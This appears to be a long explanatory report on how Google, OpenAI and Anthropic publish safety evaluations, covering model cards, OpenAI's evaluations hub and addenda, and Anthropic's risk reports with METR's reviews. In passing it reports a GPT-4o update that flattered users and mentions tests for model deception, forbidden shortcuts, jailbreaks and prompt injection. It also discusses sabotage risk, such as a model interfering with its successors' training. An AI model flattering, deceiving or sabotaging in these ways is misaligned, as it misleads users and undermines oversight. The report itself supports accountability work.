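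OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, released in April. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. The White House pledge leaves room for this argument, since it covers only models more powerful than the "current" frontier. If "current" means the day of release, a company never has to report on its second-best model, however capable that model is. If it means July 2023, when GPT-4 was at the frontier, the pledge almost certainly covers GPT-4.1.

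The practical objection to OpenAI's argument is that a model can be dangerous without being the best. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model. The evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would have withheld it. Kahn and Nolan note that without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4.1's risks had passed that level.

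Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but safety experts criticised it for lack of detail. It was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The problem with Meta's card was its content, which a deadline alone would not have improved.

Elon Musk's company xAI was criticised for publishing no report at all. It released Grok 4 in July, and TIME reported at the end of August, at least 29 days later, that xAI had yet to publish any safety report on the model. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but these set no deadline or trigger for reports, so it too could say that it had not broken its word.

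### Google's reports since then

The public waited 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, but by 2026 Google was publishing much sooner. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reports that Google announced its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and released it to developers, businesses and paying subscribers on 13 October. The model card on Google DeepMind's list is also dated 13 October.

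By thezvi's count in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the card is 14 pages long and the safety and security report that comes with it is 217 pages. The cover of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated only October, so the report came out at most 18 days after the general release. It was probably available on release day, 13 October, because Google published a post about the model's safety that day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* by Dragan and Popa (2026). The report has sections on independent outside testing for weapons-related risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. In 2025, Google's first card did not mention outside testing.

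*What is Gemini 4 Argon*, in The Indian Express, reports that Google began giving the model to trusted cybersecurity defenders in its Fairwind Program on 30 September, 13 days before the date on the card. CNA adds that members of this programme get a version without the usual limits on hacking. So the first people outside Google to use Argon had access to its most dangerous abilities about two weeks before the general release.

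That gap is easier to defend than the one in 2025. The partners were vetted and had a defensive purpose, and the parliamentarians had asked Google to count from public access, which had not begun on 30 September. Google also said it was taking part in a voluntary US government process for access to models before release. However, a commitment that counted from the first outside user's access would have made the Argon card 13 days late unless Google had published an earlier version. Developers that release models in stages need to specify which stage counts.

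Besides Argon, Google DeepMind's list of model cards shows other signs of a change. It gives 18 November 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2 September 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the days Google released those models. It also has separate cards for several specialised versions, such as those for audio and images, which partly answers Bankston's worry about one report per family.

The list doesn't reliably show delays, though, because it gives only the date Google last updated each card. A card last updated on its model's release day must have been public by then. A later date could mean that Google published the card late, or that it published on time and corrected the card afterwards. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025, although the first card came out in April. If Google also listed the original publication dates, anyone could calculate the delay for every model.

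It is hard to say how much of the improvement the old pledges caused. They were already in place in 2025, when Google published late. Since then, the company has faced public criticism, and California and the European Union have introduced legal duties to publish. In a passage of the Argon report that thezvi quotes, Google writes, "We chose to expand our reporting," and explains that capabilities are advancing quickly and the risks call for more openness. That may well be sincere, but a company can reverse a choice more easily than a promise to publish by a set date.

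A duty that begins at release also leaves out models that never reach the public. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June 2026, but in September the company announced that it no longer planned to release the model. The list has no card for it. Neither the White House pledge nor a stricter version with a deadline counted from release would require Google to publish any safety tests it ran on the model.

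## OpenAI's safety evaluations hub: continuing publication without a schedule

Google's two pledges concerned new models, but a developer can also change a model that people already use. On 14 May 2025 OpenAI opened its safety evaluations hub, a web page where it said it would keep posting test results after a model's launch, though it set no dates. OpenAI now publishes results for updated models on a different site, often on the day of the update, and still promises no schedule.

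### Two disputes before the hub

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it agreed with almost anything, and some shared conversations in which it praised them after they described killing animals. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. On 2 May it explained that it had given users' ratings of answers too much weight in training, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery. The update had scored well before release because none of the tests measured excessive agreement. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

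OpenAI promised to announce future updates, even small ones, and to explain their known limitations. The hub opened 12 days later. None of its tests measured excessive agreement either, so readers could not have used it to spot another overly agreeable update.

An older dispute concerned o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests on what it called a near-final version, which outside red-teamers also tested. It ran some other tests, including those for disallowed content, on the released version. OpenAI disclosed this in the system card and argued that the earlier results still applied because its last round of training had only made the model better at following formats and instructions. Critics thought a safety report should describe the product people use. In April 2025 a former employee told the Financial Times that it was bad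 practice to release a different model from the one evaluated.

OpenAI's argument is reasonable for some dangerous capabilities, since a little extra training in following instructions is unlikely to teach a model much virology. It is weaker for behaviour, because the GPT-4o update was also a modest round of further training and it changed how the model treated people. OpenAI could have answered its critics by rerunning a sample of the o1 tests on the released version.

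### What the hub showed

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) let readers choose a test and compare the scores of several OpenAI models. It covered four groups of tests, all on text.

| Group | What OpenAI tested | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Requests for content that OpenAI forbids, in a standard set and a harder one, and harmless requests | The share of answers without forbidden content, and the share of harmless requests that the model fulfilled |
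| Jailbreaks | Prompts meant to get around the model's safety training, from human red-teamers and an academic benchmark called StrongReject | How often the model stayed safe |
| Hallucinations | 4,000 short factual questions (SimpleQA) and questions about people (PersonQA), without web access | Accuracy, and how often the model made up an answer |
| Instruction hierarchy | Conflicting instructions from the system, the developer and the user | How often the model followed the highest-ranking instruction |

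Disallowed content needs both measures because a model could avoid producing anything forbidden by refusing every request. For StrongReject, OpenAI reported how safe the model was against the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. If a tester tries 20 techniques on one prompt and two of them get a harmful answer, the model has stayed safe in 90% of the attempts but scores zero for that prompt, because those two techniques are the most effective tenth. A strict measure makes sense because attackers will reuse whichever technique works.

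OpenAI left out its tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, and referred readers to its system cards and other release documents. It called the selection a "subset" and a "snapshot", but did not explain how it had chosen the tests or promise to keep any of them. It could therefore have dropped a test on which a new model did badly without breaking a promise. The four groups probably suited a frequently updated page because software can score most of them automatically, whereas a test for weapons-related skills may need experts and can reveal dangerous details.

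### The scorecard promised in 2023

In its first safety framework, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI said it would maintain a scorecard and update it regularly, but it did not say how often. The scorecard would rate four dangers (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy) as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. Such ratings give readers much less information than the tests behind them.

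In practice, the scorecard became part of the documents for individual releases, such as the system cards for GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024 and its card on 8 August, 87 days later, so even these ratings could appear long after a model's release.

OpenAI published a revised framework on 15 April 2025, a month before the hub opened. It replaced the scorecard with a "capabilities report", which goes first to an internal group of safety advisers. OpenAI said it would publish its findings for major deployments, but again set no deadline. Even with the hub, readers still have to look in the newest system card for the latest ratings.

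### How often OpenAI updated the hub

OpenAI said the hub would allow it to share results "on an ongoing basis" and that it would update the page "periodically". *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* (Wiggers, 2025) reported that the company intended to do this with "major model updates". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* presented the page as a response to claims that OpenAI wasn't taking safety seriously, and Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* said to expect regular updates. But "periodically" could mean every month or every three years, and OpenAI would decide which updates were major.

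It is unclear how often OpenAI has updated the hub since then, or whether it still does. Like Google's list of model cards, the page showed only the date of the latest update. An unofficial copy stored in February 2026 still gives the launch date, 14 May 2025, but whoever made the copy may have taken the text months earlier.

OpenAI does list its revisions to newer documents. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and had added six dated entries to the change log by the end of the month. In one, it says it corrected the scores on HealthBench, a health test, because it had set the test up wrongly. In another, it says it removed a chart to reduce confusion. Readers would need a saved copy of the card to see the old chart or scores, but they at least know that something changed and when.

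### Addenda for updated models

By early 2026 OpenAI's main safety page was directing readers to a separate site called Deployment Safety. According to OpenAI, the site shows how deployed models perform in evaluations, which risks the company measures and how it improves its systems over time. It contains system cards for new models and addenda for updates and variants.

The site covers more than the hub did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has sections on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, risks that OpenAI left off the hub. But the hub put many models' scores for one test in one place. A reader of the new site has to open several documents to follow a test over time.

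An early addendum shows how useful these documents can be. On 3 October 2025, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the 15 August version. Both columns of results are labelled with the date of the version tested, which avoids the uncertainty about versions in the o1 dispute. OpenAI published the addendum on 27 October, 24 days after people began using the new version.

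| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health, acceptable answers | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance, acceptable answers | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Threatening harassment, acceptable answers | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Extremism, acceptable answers | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Scores rose in 12 of the 13 categories of disallowed content and fell slightly for extremism. The new version also resisted jailbreaks better in all four groups of prompts OpenAI tried. But it answered fewer factual questions correctly and made up more answers. OpenAI published that decline in an addendum about an improvement, where a company that reported selectively would have been tempted to leave it out.

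Chance could explain some of the decline. With 4,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores near 50% is about 1.1 percentage points. The 2-point fall in accuracy is 1.8 standard errors, which is of borderline statistical significance. The 3-point rise in hallucinations is 2.7 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. OpenAI rounded the scores to whole percentage points, so the unrounded differences could be up to a point larger or smaller.

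OpenAI could have given a clearer answer by reporting how many questions changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, because both versions were tested on the same questions. If 300 answers changed from right to wrong and 220 from wrong to right, the net loss would be 80 questions, or 2 points, with a standard error of about √(300 + 220), or 23 questions. The same 2-point fall would be 3.5 standard errors and hard to dismiss as chance. Readers cannot do even the rough calculation for extremism, because OpenAI does not give the number of prompts.

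The large gains need more caution than the small losses. OpenAI wrote the mental health and emotional reliance tests for this update and ran them on the August version afterwards. It says it built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which puts the old version at a disadvantage. For example, two versions could each mishandle 100 out of the same 1,000 conversations, with only 10 in common. On a test built from the 100 that the old version mishandled, the old version would score 0% and the new one 90%, even though they are equally good overall.

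The real improvement was probably still substantial. OpenAI says its work with the experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. Failures on the two new tests fell by about 90% and 95%, so the gain on the tests may be somewhat larger than the real one. OpenAI also warns that error rates on these difficult cases do not represent ordinary use.

### The updates of 2026

A year later the addenda covered many more subjects. OpenAI published the update *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, 15 days after it first added information about those two models to the Astra card. Like the GPT-5 addendum, the update covers harmful requests, images, jailbreaks and hallucinations. It also covers users under 18, prompt injection, health, and attackers who adapt over several turns of a conversation. Other tests check whether the models obey restrictions and whether they deceive users, including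 when a search tool is broken. OpenAI now has several mental health tests, including one in which simulated users put pressure on the model.

On 26 October OpenAI followed this with its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), about a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. Many of the sections are the same as in the update for Sol and Luna. The addendum also reports a test of whether the model will take a forbidden shortcut when one is available in a difficult hacking exercise.

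OpenAI has mostly become quicker as well. It published the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) on 12 November 2025, the day it released those models. It also published *GPT-5.6* (2026) on 6 August, the same day as the ChatGPT update it covers. Between 9 July and 17 November 2026, the company never went more than 34 days without adding a card or addendum to the site.

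This pace is better than many firm schedules would require, but it depends on releases. If OpenAI left a model unchanged for a year, no release would prompt it to publish new results, even if users discovered new jailbreaks. If OpenAI fell behind, it could also stop writing addenda without breaking a promise, because it has only established a habit.

| Element | Safety evaluations hub | Documents on the Deployment Safety site |
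|---|---|---|
| Scope | Four groups of text tests that OpenAI selected | Tests that OpenAI selects for each release, including dangerous-capability tests in the main cards |
| Trigger | "Major model updates", which OpenAI did not define | In practice, a new or updated model |
| Deadline | None | None, though documents often appear on release day |
| Content | Scores for each test and model | Scores, usually beside an earlier model's, with explanations |
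| Withholding rule | None, since OpenAI promised only a subset | OpenAI decides case by case |
| Outside check | None | Some outside tests, such as Gray Swan's prompt injection tests of Astra |
| Consequence | None | None attached to the practice itself |

### Why scores from different years rarely match

A fixed schedule alone would not show whether models are getting safer, because the tests change too. One reason is saturation, when nearly every model gets nearly full marks and the test no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives saturation as the reason for the harder disallowed content tests, which are drawn from real conversations. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it has stopped using two prompt injection tests because recent models saturate them. Astra also scored 99.99% on the instruction hierarchy tests.

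Suppose one model fails once in 1,000 attempts and another once in 10,000. On a test with 1,000 prompts, the first has a 37% chance of a perfect score and the second a 90% chance. Both will often get perfect scores, even though the first is ten times as likely to fail on any given prompt.

When success rates are close to 100%, failure rates are more informative. OpenAI reports that robustness to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. The failure rate therefore fell by about 94%, from 3.77% to 0.21%, although robustness rose by less than 4 percentage points.

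A saturated test can still show that a later model has gotten worse. OpenAI uses the same idea when it checks that Astra resists jailbreaks that testers found in earlier periods. It could keep old tests in its public reports to catch such declines, which would take little effort if software can run and score them.

The measures have changed along with the prompts. In the 2025 addendum, OpenAI counted answers that did not contain disallowed output. In the Astra card, it reports a "safe completion rate", which also covers the model's actions. OpenAI runs the main set of harmful requests without the safeguards its products add around the model, but it tested answers to users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. Putting all these percentages on one chart would therefore mix pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results.

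Model names can also be ambiguous. The update of 6 August 2026 gave ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, stayed on the July version. Both versions have the same name, so OpenAI distinguishes them by month in its report.

OpenAI warns readers about this problem. The Astra card includes comparison scores for older models, but these may come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. Scores that appear only in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because the policies, prompts and grading software may all have changed.

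### Keeping a series going when the test changes

The remedy is to run both the old test and the new one on at least one model for one reporting period. In this invented example, the developer switches to a harder test between models B and C.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | Not run |
| B | 98% | 70% |
| C | Not run | 80% |

The new test's result for B lets readers see that C did better than B on the same questions. Without it, they would see only 96%, 98% and 80%, and might conclude that C was much less safe than B. Even with B's result, they can't convert A's 96% into a score on the new test, because one overlapping model does not show how the two scales relate in general. Running A on the new test would help, if the developer has kept a working copy of A.

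A change of grading software is easier to handle, because the developer can regrade stored answers without running the old model again. Suppose B scored 70% with the old grader and C scores 80% with the new one. If the new grader gives B's old answers 76%, 6 points of the 10-point increase come from the change of grader and 4 from the change of model.

OpenAI already does some of this. It ran its new mental health tests on both the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant and its replacement. When it revised some of its alignment tests in September 2026, it ran Astra on the new versions and put the results in an appendix to the card for comparison with the original scores. Outsiders usually cannot run missing tests later, because they lose access to a model when the company withdraws it. A developer that wants to continue its series of results has to run the overlapping tests before it retires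 the old version, or keep a copy that its staff can test.

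## Anthropic's reporting intervals: from three months to risk reports

OpenAI promised to update its hub "periodically" without saying how often, whereas Anthropic set a specific interval from the start. In September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to evaluate its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. It later admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and it doubled the interval to six months. In 2026 it rewrote the policy around risk reports, which it must publish every three to six months.

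### Three days late

The three-month interval was a deadline for testing, not publishing. On 15 October 2024, Anthropic replaced its first policy with version 2.0 and reviewed how well it had followed the old one. The review is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had completed its most recent evaluations three days late. It said the delay gave its teams time to improve elicitation (getting a model to perform as well as it can), and it judged the risk to be minimal.

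The precise interval was useful because a promise to test "regularly" would not have shown that the tests were three days late. But Anthropic had to identify the delay itself, since outsiders did not know when the tests had finished. If Anthropic had left the delay out of its review, the public would have had no reason to suspect one. With drug trials, anyone can check the American registry to see whether a trial is overdue.

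A one-week grace period would have covered a three-day delay, but Anthropic gave a broader reason for doubling the interval. According to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month cycle had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. This is plausible, since full red-teaming alone can take several weeks, but Anthropic published no evidence that its hurried tests had missed anything.

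The longer interval also has the drawback that the evidence is older. The last round of tests is on average half an interval old, so the average age of the evidence rises from six weeks to three months. Version 2.0 limited this by also requiring an assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. A model trained with twice the computing power and twice the efficiency would count as a fourfold increase.

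Anthropic's review listed three other shortfalls. Some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without these techniques, a dangerous model can look harmless, so this shortfall probably mattered more than the delay. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and it began to track such gaps. It had also replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without amending the policy, and its tests in one field were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required.

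Anthropic changed its practice in response to the missing elicitation, but for the other three shortfalls it changed the policy. Each change may have been sensible, but a company that writes its own rules and judges whether it has broken them will often find it easier to change a rule than to follow it.

### Sabotage risk reports

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. Such a report assesses whether a model, acting on its own, might contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by interfering with the training of its successors. In an earlier pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

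Anthropic's policy at the time required a formal case about misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend) once a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that the judgement was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. Because it had promised a report for any clearly stronger model, it no longer had to settle that question before reporting. It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February 2026, as promised.

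Outsiders can check this trigger more easily than a capability threshold, because they can run public benchmarks on two released models and see which is stronger. The promise had no deadline, though.

METR (2026) published its outside review of the Opus 4.6 report on 12 March, 30 days after the report came out. METR reviewed two versions, one dated 11 February and one it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the newer one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly but could have added analysis in some places.

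### The rules in version 3

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic has revised it four times since. The table gives the reporting rules in version 3.4, in force since 8 July.

| Element | Rule in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Scope | All public models, and internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly more risk of misalignment or automated research than those in an earlier Risk Report |
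| Trigger | The calendar, the release of a significantly more capable model, or Anthropic's finding that it has a significantly riskier internal model |
| Deadline | Three to six months between Risk Reports, and 30 days after a finding about an internal model |
| Content | Test results, safeguards, the remaining risk, and why the benefits justify it |
| Withholding rule | Anthropic may redact for legal, commercial, safety, privacy or other reasons, but must disclose that each redaction exists |
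| Outside check | A review is compulsory in two situations, described below |
| Consequence | None for a late report |

Each Risk Report describes the company as it was on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic publishes every six months and always uses the full 30 days, the information in its latest report will be about seven months old just before the next one comes out, and four months old on average. With a report every three months, it would be about four months old at most, and two and a half on average.

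Anthropic must publish off-cycle updates to fill some of these gaps. When it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, but outsiders cannot tell when it makes that finding.

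In each risk report, Anthropic must describe its capability and alignment evaluations for each model in scope, give their results, and explain how well the model's safeguards work. It must state whether it believes it has crossed any of the policy's thresholds. It must also revisit the previous report, describe any changes in safeguards since then, and review decisions to use new models internally.

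The policy does not specify which tests to run. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in version 2.0 because fixed tests can miss new risks and go out of date. Its staff must instead make an argument from all the evidence. They can use a better test as soon as they have one, but the company can also choose its evidence after seeing the results, which pre-registration would prevent.

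Anthropic aims to give a brief reason for each redaction but warns that many reasons will be very general. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, so staff can object if the public version is misleading. Employees can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. The Trust, an independent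 body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can also demand a review at any time.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the Trust has to approve them. Reviewers need experience with dangerous-capability evaluations and must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on companies like it. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report, including on whether the redactions are reasonable. They can't reveal confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

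Anthropic also promises to commission an outside check roughly once a year on whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but it does not promise to publish the result.

### Four revisions in 134 days

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) already contained the three-to-six-month interval and most of the required contents. These are the main changes since then that affect reporting.

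| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated research and changes how Anthropic uses internal feedback on drafts |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews, gives it approval of reviewers, and requires regular briefings for it |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the rules for off-cycle updates and the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
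| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Introduces the coverage date, requires disclosure of redactions, revises the threshold for automated research, limits who must see the unredacted report, and lets reviewers divide the sections among themselves |

Some of these changes made the rules stricter, since version 3.0 only required Anthropic to consult the Trust about reviewers and allowed it to redact material without disclosing the redactions. Other changes loosened the rules. Version 3.0 promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance and required comments from "separate internal reviewers", whereas version 3.4 requires only internal feedback.

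The requirement to cover internal models also narrowed. Under version 3.0, a Risk Report had to cover an internal model that posed significantly more risk than the public models under any of the policy's thresholds, including those for biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.4, only risks from misalignment and automated research count. The change may be justified because outsiders can't ask an internal model for help with a weapon. But Anthropic's recommendations in the same policy treat model theft as one route to such weapons, and a thief could steal an unreleased model too.

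The coverage date soon affected which models Anthropic had to cover. The second Risk Report appeared on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, the earliest that the new rule allowed. Under version 3.0, the report would have had to cover every model that was public on 14 August, including Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released between the two dates. Anthropic had announced the change five weeks before the report, explaining that late additions made it harder to be thorough. Announcing the change in advance was better than changing the rule after a breach. Still, thezvi (2026) remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier and "now it seems like quite a while".

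All four revisions came between the first Risk Report and the second, so anyone comparing the two reports has to check which rules applied to each. Anthropic makes this manageable by keeping the old versions online, most of them with marked-up changes, and by including a section on the policy changes in the August report.

Anthropic can also change the policy without advance notice. The board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. If a report were about to miss the six-month limit, Anthropic could extend the limit to nine months the day before the deadline. It has not done this, but to rule it out, it would have to promise that a longer interval applies only after the next report is published.

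### Two Risk Reports and their reviews

Anthropic has published two Risk Reports under version 3. It describes the February 2026 report as the first under that policy, and version 3.0 links to it. The August report came 171 days after 24 February, ten days before the six-month limit. The next is due by 14 February 2027.

METR has reviewed both Risk Reports and the sabotage report. Its reviews of the Risk Reports covered only the section on automated research.

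| Report | Published | METR's review | Days between | METR's main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 10 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 30 | The evidence is generally clear but needs more analysis in places |
| First Risk Report | 24 February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 73 | The report does not adequately support its conclusion |
| Second Risk Report | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 83 | The risk was low, but Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold |

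In the first Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the argument for that rating in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A published report is meant to let outsiders check the argument, so the argument needs to be strong even if the conclusion is correct. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review together because Anthropic was planning changes to the public report.

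In the second report, Anthropic corrected some of its earlier statements. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had left its biological weapons filters off for eleven months in 133 million exchanges with contractors. The company downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February and raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic might have disclosed the gap anyway, but the policy required it to describe, by a set date, cases where its safeguards had deviated from what the previous report described.

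METR's second review went far deeper than an ordinary reader could. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for this work, though AI companies have given it access to their models and usage credits. But the review came out almost halfway through the longest interval permitted before the next report. A shorter review of the main claims, published within a month, would have reached readers while the report was still fairly new.

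The policy did not require this second review. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested one when the report came out, and he thought the Trust should request one next time. Because Anthropic invited METR voluntarily, it could choose not to invite a reviewer for the third report unless one of the compulsory conditions applied.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

METR's dispute with the August report concerned the threshold for automated research. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if AI progress is twice as fast as before, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. It also considers the threshold crossed if it has models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

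In the public version, Anthropic wrote that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. "Less than 2" could also describe a factor of 1.2, which would worry a reader much less than 1.97. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review but left the figure in, which suggests that it was not too sensitive to publish in August.

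The gap between 1.97 and 2 is also far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. In a broader study, METR's best guess for the acceleration as of October was about 2, but it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore called it only "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the October findings and thought the threshold already looked crossed, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

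METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that estimate, which made the dispute harder to judge from outside. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

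His argument is serious because, in this case, the evidence of the danger also shows how to cause it. METR responded by stating whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material. OpenAI's pilot allows Apollo Research to do much the same.

### A threshold met between reports

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in the prospectus for its planned public share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy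 page.

The reporting rules did not clearly require an earlier or fuller announcement. Off-cycle updates depend on a particular model, released or in internal use, but Anthropic based its decision on expected models and the general trend. The next Risk Report was up to three months away. However, McCandlish had said on 5 November that the company would report within weeks on where it stood against its policy.

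It is also unclear whether this decision requires an outside review of the next Risk Report. The rule applies when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. But Anthropic stated the day before the filing, in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not believe the model had crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain. Anthropic could therefore say that it has met the threshold as a company but that none of its models has.

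Such a reading would defeat the purpose of the rule, because the policy uses this threshold to define highly capable models. Anthropic could settle the matter by committing now to a review of the next report. The Trust could also request a review under either reading.

Anthropic reportedly paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). During such a pause, no general release can trigger an off-cycle update, but a scheduled Risk Report is still due by 14 February.

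### The dispute over version 3

The 2026 rewrite changed more than the reporting rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3 drops that unconditional limit. It separates plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other companies do from recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic says it cannot follow alone.

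Anthropic argues mainly that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change within the company, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. The three-month interval offers some support for his view, if Anthropic is right that it pushed staff to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones.

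Anthropic still commits to some limits, but only conditionally. It promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, a clear lead over its competitors and no strong argument that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are worse. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

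thezvi's objection is that people relied on the old promise. They made important decisions on the understanding that Anthropic would stop if it could not make its models safe, and they cannot take those decisions back. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before breaking the commitment, but thinks it has made future promises harder to believe, both from Anthropic and from other AI companies.

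Critics also doubt the value of what replaced the limit. Anthropic set out its safety goals in a new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and describes them as public goals on which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments". It promises to try not to weaken goals merely because it cannot reach them, and it archives the old ones.

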